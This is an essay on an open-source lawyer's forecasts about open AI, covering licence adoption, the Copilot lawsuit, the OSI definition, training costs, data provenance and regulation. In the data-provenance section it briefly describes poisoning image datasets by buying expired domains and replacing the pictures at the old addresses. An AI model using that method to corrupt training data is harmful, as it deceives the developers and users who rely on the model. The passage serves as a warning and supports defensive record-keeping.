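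GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, reviewed the licence in *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023). The review cites Villa and Kyle Mitchell for the concern that some requirements may be too vague to comply with. GitLab also objected to the word "open" in the licence's name and warned that its bans might conflict with future laws. It still judged the licence a net benefit because it would deter some harmful uses and signal that ethics matter even when a model is free, but it offered no evidence of deterrence. Like Muñoz Ferrandis, GitLab mainly defends the licence as a way to send a message, which a model card can also do.

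### How many models use RAIL

Villa was right that the licences would spread quickly. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 RAIL repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022, about 1% of the model repositories that had a licence. The share reached 10% in January 2023 and 24% a year later, when 41,700 of 174,163 licensed repositories used RAIL. Only Apache was more common, but RAIL came fourth by number of downloads, so the most popular models tended to use other licences.

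In June 2025 the Critical Science Reading Group counted 77,022 models under OpenRAIL licences, out of 1,785,408 on Hugging Face. That share, 4.3%, is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 24%, because the 2025 total includes models with no licence and the earlier study left them out. The group's slides obscure this difference by presenting the earlier study's total, 174,163, as the number of all models on Hugging Face in 2024.

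A comparison with Apache avoids the problem, because both counts give figures for it:

| | January 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL models | 41,700 | 77,022 |
| Apache models | about 66,400 | 288,171 |
| RAIL models per 100 Apache models | 63 | 27 |

RAIL use therefore nearly doubled while Apache use more than quadrupled. The two studies may have grouped the RAIL variants differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

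The 2025 figures also support Villa's idea that popular software spreads its licence. The RAIL version written for Stable Diffusion covered 28,613 models, while BLOOM's original licence covered only 1,785. Bans on particular uses have also spread beyond RAIL licences. Meta put them in its Llama 2 licence, which covered another 3,566 repositories in January 2024. Villa's view of the bans may have been more accurate than his view of the licences that introduced them.

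### The Copilot lawsuit

RAIL's drafters hoped that copyright would let developers control how people use a model. Shortly before Villa's talk in November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of their code in AI models. The suit concerned Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and Codex, the OpenAI model behind it, which OpenAI had trained on millions of projects on GitHub. The programmers' licences allowed re-use but required credit, and the programmers alleged that the tools reproduced their code without it. According to the Linux news site LWN, they wanted the court to make Copilot include licence and attribution information with its output, and made nine separate requests for damages.

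On his slides Villa asked whether training was "an achilles heel for ML" and who else might bring similar cases against other models. He explained on Go Time that nearly everything people write down is under copyright, and that training begins by copying it, first from a disk into memory and then into the arrays the program uses for its calculations. If each copy needs permission, a developer who trains on millions of works could face claims from any of their owners.

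Villa thought GitHub was "probably actually safe" on this point. He compared the case to Google Book Search. Google had copied whole books, but a court accepted this because the search was valuable and Google made it hard to read more than a fraction of any book. He also thought programmers who used Copilot would be fine 99% of the time, the exception being anyone using it to reimplement another company's programming interface. Such projects normally rely on programmers who can swear they have never seen the original, and nobody could swear that for Copilot.

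Villa had a separate worry about section 1202 of US copyright law, which forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or the terms of a licence. He asked on the slides whether it might be "an achilles heel for fair use". Fair use is a defence against infringement claims, but a section 1202 claim is separate, so a company might win on fair use and still have to pay for the missing notices. EFF (2025) made the same argument while the case was on appeal. It warned that a broad reading would create a freestanding right of attribution and threaten people whose use of a work was otherwise lawful. Villa contrasted American law with the EU's right to mine data, which he said on the OSI panel essentially makes training opt-out.

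Villa told WIRED, in *This Copyright Lawsuit Could Shape the Future of Generative AI* (2022), that the suit would be a "landmark case" if it did not settle. He was also frustrated by calls for maximum copyright to protect open-source communities, since the free software movement had once wanted to reduce copyright's power over programmers. The plaintiffs could fairly answer that their licences had always relied on copyright, and that credit was a small thing to ask in return.

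The courts have so far rejected the programmers' claim under section 1202. In July 2024, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim for good because the programmers had not shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs, but he left part of the suit intact (Law360, *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, 2024). That September he allowed an immediate appeal on the section 1202 question (Venable, *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

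The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote for a panel that accepted the programmers' right to sue, because they faced a substantial risk of injury, but rejected their claim about Copilot's output. The judges held that the tools create new works that never contained the notices, rather than removing notices from an existing copy of a work. Writing for EFF the same day, Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers.

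The ruling removes much of the threat that Villa saw to fair use, at least for generated code in those states. It does not answer his question about training. The judges refused to consider the programmers' theory about the code that went into the models because the programmers had not given the court sufficient notice of it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The appeal covered only section 1202, so the claims that Tigar left intact in 2024 can still go ahead in his court.

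## The 2023 survey of open AI, its forecasts and its readers

In mid-June 2023 Villa surveyed six months of news about open AI in his newsletter. The survey ran to more than 4,000 words, and he condensed it for a national report by OpenUK, a non-profit that promotes open technology in Britain. In the short version, *AI and Open* (2023), he argued that nobody had yet defined open AI, that cheaper training had made it plausible, and that it reached well beyond software. He also argued that governments would regulate open AI, and that it had "a tonne of opportunities" unless they crushed it.

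### A definition without agreement

Villa expected a definition of open AI soon, because the Open Knowledge Foundation and the OSI were both working on one. The OSI released its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sixteen months later, on 28 October 2024. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) described the lack of an open data requirement as a gap that somebody would eventually have to fill.

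The Open Source Initiative (OSI) started from the question Villa had left open on his 2022 slide: what is the preferred form for modifying an AI system? The OSI says nobody had a clear answer when it began. Its own answer consists of the weights, the code, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the OSI found no ambiguity about the weights but acknowledged a "heated debate" over its draft account of the preferred form.

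Maffulli (2024), in *Members Newsletter*, reported that two research models, Ai2's OLMo and Pythia, met the draft definition, while Llama, Falcon, Grok and Mistral failed. He took the results as a sign that the draft was working, since the OSI had expected them. But the developers of OLMo and Pythia had both published their training data, so both models would have done well under a stricter rule on data too. The hard case is a model whose developer describes the training data thoroughly but releases none of it.

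Gall (2024) collected the objections in *The Open Source AI Definition*. Julien Sobrier of the security company Endor Labs wanted the whole chain, including the training set, to be open. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, speaking for herself, thought the OSI should not have attempted a definition. She regards AI as a shifting market, like "cloud" or "mobile", and would have defined its components instead. This is close to Villa's habit of asking which part is open. She also said that legislators will not adopt a definition that keeps changing. Tracy Hinds of the OSI replied that the definition gives developers a meaningful right to fork, and that the OSI would keep improving it.

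The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) was harsher, writing in *OSI AI* that the OSI could no longer claim consensus after so much public controversy over training data, and that calling its text the industry's "first" definition invited others to write their own. Heather Meeker, another open-source lawyer, also calls the data "really the sticking point" in Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*. Villa was right that a definition was coming, but it did not end the argument.

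Villa's opinion of the finished OSAID is unknown. His March 2024 call for a single standard and his 2025 post on what different groups need are each consistent with either supporting or rejecting it. In Intel's mid-2024 podcast interview *Open Source is Critical Infrastructure*, he said he wished the older generation would accept that it cannot just "wag our fingers" and say that something isn't open source. He said so many people had joined the movement that it had to teach its ideas again. This advice concerns manners and education and doesn't address the dispute over data.

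### What training costs

By 2023 Villa no longer thought the cost of training ruled out open AI. He wrote that the cost was dropping from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of thousands, even for large models. He also pointed to LoRA and QLoRA, two methods that allow some kinds of training on a desktop machine.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, if W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and perhaps 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. QLoRA also saves memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits.

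Villa was right about this kind of training, at least for small models. At four bits each, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026), and its weights would need about 800 gigabytes at the same precision, so few hobbyists could adapt it at home.

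His figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars is plausible for part of the work on a capable model. Ai2's extra run for Olmo 3.1 used 224 chips for 21 days, or about 113,000 chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run cost roughly $226,000. That excludes the cost of all the earlier training, and competing with the best models costs far more. *What comes next with open models*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects, puts the cost of taking part well at billions of dollars.

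Villa was already more cautious in TWiT's *FLOSS Weekly 756 Transcript* (2023), recorded on 1 November 2023. He said that the hardware made AI "sort of a powerful company's game right now", and that Facebook could get away with calling its models open because it had so much hardware. He recalled that programmers had to build free software on proprietary systems such as Solaris and AIX until they had Linux, which was free. He said AI might become cheap and easy in the same way, "or maybe it won't".

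In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi identifies a weakness in the comparison with Linux. Engineers can donate their labour to an open-source project, as volunteers did for much of Linux, but training a model also takes hardware and energy that somebody has to buy.

### Who looks after open data

Villa thought that open AI also involved open culture, privacy and antitrust law. Volunteers had built some of the best public collections of data, on Wikipedia and on commercial sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, and he thought this gave them a standing they lacked in other areas of technology policy. It also gave them the burden of dealing with abusive material. Wikipedia has elaborate systems for this, but he described the equivalent efforts at LAION and C4, two large data sets collected from the web, as non-existent. Open projects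 had no equivalent to the large teams of moderators, often traumatised by the work, that companies with proprietary models paid in places like Kenya.

This was the most accurate warning in the survey. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes LAION-5B, a list of billions of links to captioned images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that it included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION responded with a safety review, which its *Ideas & discussion* page lists. Such links could enter the data set without anyone at LAION taking or hosting the pictures, because a program gathered the links and no moderator checked them.

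The case also complicates another of Villa's forecasts. He saw a "distinct possibility" that a European non-profit would bring together many data sources or models, which would increase accountability and reduce developers' liability. LAION was already a European non-profit doing much of this for data. When researchers found the abusive material, LAION had to answer for it, though it had far less money than the companies that had used its list.

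Moderation deals only with material that people know is harmful. On *FLOSS Weekly*, the host Doc Searls complained that image generators could not draw a plain AM radio tower without covering it in dishes. Villa explained that the web probably has many more pictures of newer towers. He said that anyone may adjust an open model's weights, but nobody would think to test for this bias without knowing about the two kinds of tower. He asked whose job it was to find such biases in an open model and answered, "We don't know."

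### The accidental supply chain

Villa developed his ideas about data later in 2023 in *AI and Open Source Software*, an essay for the data-science website KDnuggets. Tidelift used the phrase "accidental supply chain" to describe how companies built products from free open source libraries and then began to treat the libraries' authors as suppliers, which surprised many of them. Modern software depends on hundreds of thousands of libraries. Villa wrote that machine learning similarly depends on thousands of data sources, and that its developers seemed ready to repeat the mistake.

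Villa's first recommendation was that developers keep records of their data so they can answer "what do we have? how did it get here?" Open-source companies can use scanners and a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, and two standards bodies were extending these lists to models and data. But many companies that trained models seemed to "shovel data into the hopper" without much tracking. Villa expected good records to take years and perhaps government intervention.

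He had evidence for the problem from the Data Provenance project, an audit he co-wrote that was led by researchers at MIT. Lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced more than 1,800 text data sets to their sources, creators and licences, and compared their findings with the information on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the data sets, and their error rate was above 50%. A developer who relied on those labels could break an author's conditions without knowing it, or avoid data that was free to use. But the audit could only establish which licence somebody had attached to a data set, and that person may not have owned all the rights, as Villa's example of the YouTube clips showed.

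Poor records are also a security risk. Villa's favourite example was an attack on image data sets that consist of web addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. An attacker can buy one and put new pictures at the old addresses, and everyone who later downloads the data set will train on those pictures.

Villa also thought developers underestimated how long people would depend on their models. Many of Tidelift's customers used software "old enough to vote", while OpenAI had withdrawn its Codex tool in less than two years and angered academics who relied on it. Somebody would have to maintain thousands of data sets for decades, but most of the money was going to companies that owned processors. Tidelift addressed this problem in software by measuring which packages its customers used, about 4,000 each on average, and paying their maintainers. Villa said on *FLOSS Weekly* that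 several maintainers earned six figures.

He therefore had a commercial interest in describing the problem this way, though the 2024 attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool, gave him good evidence in the case of software. A tired volunteer had let a helpful stranger take over some of the work, and the stranger planted a back door. The analogy fits data less well. If the maintainer of a library fixes a fault, users can install the new version, but if the author of a web page corrects an error, models already trained on the page don't change. Many web authors also never offered their work as a component.

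Unlike software maintainers, they can cut off the supply. Villa told Intel about another paper he had co-written, in which researchers used the Internet Archive to track the terms of service of major websites that appear in training data. Within a year, many sites had added restrictions. Reddit had just changed its settings so that Google was the only search engine that could copy its pages. Villa said one could "see the commons being enclosed in real time". He did not blame Reddit, but he called it a sad moment and doubted that the restrictions would work. The volunteer collections that he had counted among open AI's strengths in 2023 were becoming harder for small developers to use.

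The essay's most successful prediction was that models would spread into "many, many niches", as open-source software had. Villa was using a small model to count traffic on his street without invading anyone's privacy. Interconnects later estimated that people upload between 1,000 and 2,000 models to Hugging Face every day. That strengthens his case for better records, because nobody can keep track of so many models by reading about them.

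### Regulation

Villa called regulation the biggest unknown for open AI. Policy work is specialised and expensive, which puts volunteers at a disadvantage, and he feared that different national rules would split communities that benefit from being global. But many proposals required transparency about training data and methods, which he thought open models were much better placed to provide than closed ones.

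The EU adopted its AI Act within a year of the survey, so Villa was right that the law would move "surprisingly quickly". Article 53 exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and business customers if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and details of its architecture and use. Like all developers of general-purpose models, they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and models that pose a "systemic risk" are not exempt. The exemption gives open models an advantage, as Villa expected, but developers qualify for it mainly by publishing weights.

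The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Two US federal agencies had spoken in favor of open models because of their benefits for competition, innovation and security, according to *open source in the age of ai*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A speaker at the Open Source Initiative's 2025 policy session said the federal government had been cautious about regulating AI and that the states were more active.

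There is some evidence for the split that Villa feared. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, withheld the rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. Villa also wondered on TWiT's programme whether governments would tolerate low-level sharing of models, as they do with MP3s, or none at all, as with images of child abuse. Three years later anyone can download Kimi K3, so practice is much closer to the treatment of MP3s.

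He also became less pessimistic about who would be heard. As the guest on *FLOSS Weekly*, Villa said that open-source people were now stakeholders. Simon Phipps, one of the two hosts, described how the European Commission had begun to invite people from projects such as Debian and Apache. Villa himself was lobbying for Tidelift. He thought the EU's planned Cyber Resilience Act, which would set security rules for software, would divide programmers into pure volunteers and fully regulated businesses, when many maintainers earn a little from consulting or donations.

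American courts may matter as much as legislators, and Villa found them harder to predict in 2024 than in 2023. He still told Intel that the answer on training was in the Google Book Search case. But judges had understood and liked book search, whereas with AI, he said, "the vibes are bad, the comprehension is bad". He said on *FLOSS Weekly* that he would rather Congress decided the question than a single judge, though he did not expect the current Congress to do so.

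### Who pays for open models

Villa expected vast investment in open AI, "led by the model of" Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion. He may have meant that Stability AI would remain the leader, or that other young companies would follow its example and give away the weights of their main product. The first prediction would be wrong, since the largest open-weight models that Willison listed when DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out were all Chinese: DeepSeek's own, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with 1.1 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.1 with 754 billion. DeepSeek and Moonshot have done what the second describes, on a scale Villa did not predict.

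It is less clear why anyone keeps paying to develop open models. Interconnects dates the change to 2025, when the success of DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded many companies that open models were a path to influence, but argues that very few have a real financial reason to build them. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports the country's laboratories, but admits that outsiders can only guess how much. He adds that Nvidia sells more chips, and to weaker customers, when many companies train models, and that academics like himself need open models for research. If the Chinese laboratories also train on the outputs of closed models, as their American rivals allege, the closed companies are bearing part of the development cost.

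This bears on the question about power that Villa added to his essay in January 2023. A developer who builds on DeepSeek's weights can keep using them under the MIT licence whatever happens to the company. But she has no guarantee that the next version will be released under the same terms, and she could not afford to train it herself.

### How people took up the newsletter

OpenUK, which speaks for open technology in Britain, made the most substantial use of the survey. It printed Villa's extract in *State of Open: The UK in 2023*, and its introduction to that part of the report closely follows his argument, including his points about the falling cost of training, the reach beyond software and the regulatory advantage of transparency. One reader answered the open-education notice *Tagged Cooltech* with "Confirmed: it's cool". GitLab cited his RAIL review, not the newsletter.

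Villa has been invited to speak more often than he has been cited. The Open Source Initiative invited him to its 2022 panel and to a 2023 webinar with the researchers Daniel McDuff and Danish Contractor on whether OpenRAIL licences should count as open-source AI licences. Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre at the University of Colorado's law school, mentions the newsletter in his speaker's biography. These organisations clearly valued Villa's opinion, but he would probably have received many of the invitations without a newsletter, because he had been a prominent open-source lawyer for years.

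No published criticism of the newsletter by name has surfaced. The sharpest disagreement with Villa's views came from Phipps on *FLOSS Weekly*. Phipps thought Google's copying of the Java programming interfaces was fair use because it made everyone's lives better. He saw a difference with AI "sucking the juices out of open source software" and making its authors redundant. Villa, who had worked on the Java case for Google, answered that Oracle had used almost the same words about Android, and that every generation believes its own objection to fair use is the exception. He conceded that Phipps might be right about the harm. The complaint has been made before, which is a reason for caution, but Google's copying did not produce a tool that could do the authors' work.

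Villa has since given more attention to such tools. He told Intel in 2024 that code might turn out to be the best use for AI, because a programmer can find a mistake at once by running a compiler. The only comparable test for a contract, he said, is a lawsuit that costs a million dollars and takes years. In February 2025 he spoke at OpenUK's conference in London. According to the abstract, *The End Of The Beginning* (2025), regulation and new tools will radically change open source after a quarter-century of "artisanal, human-centric coding", and the question is how people can see this as a fresh start.
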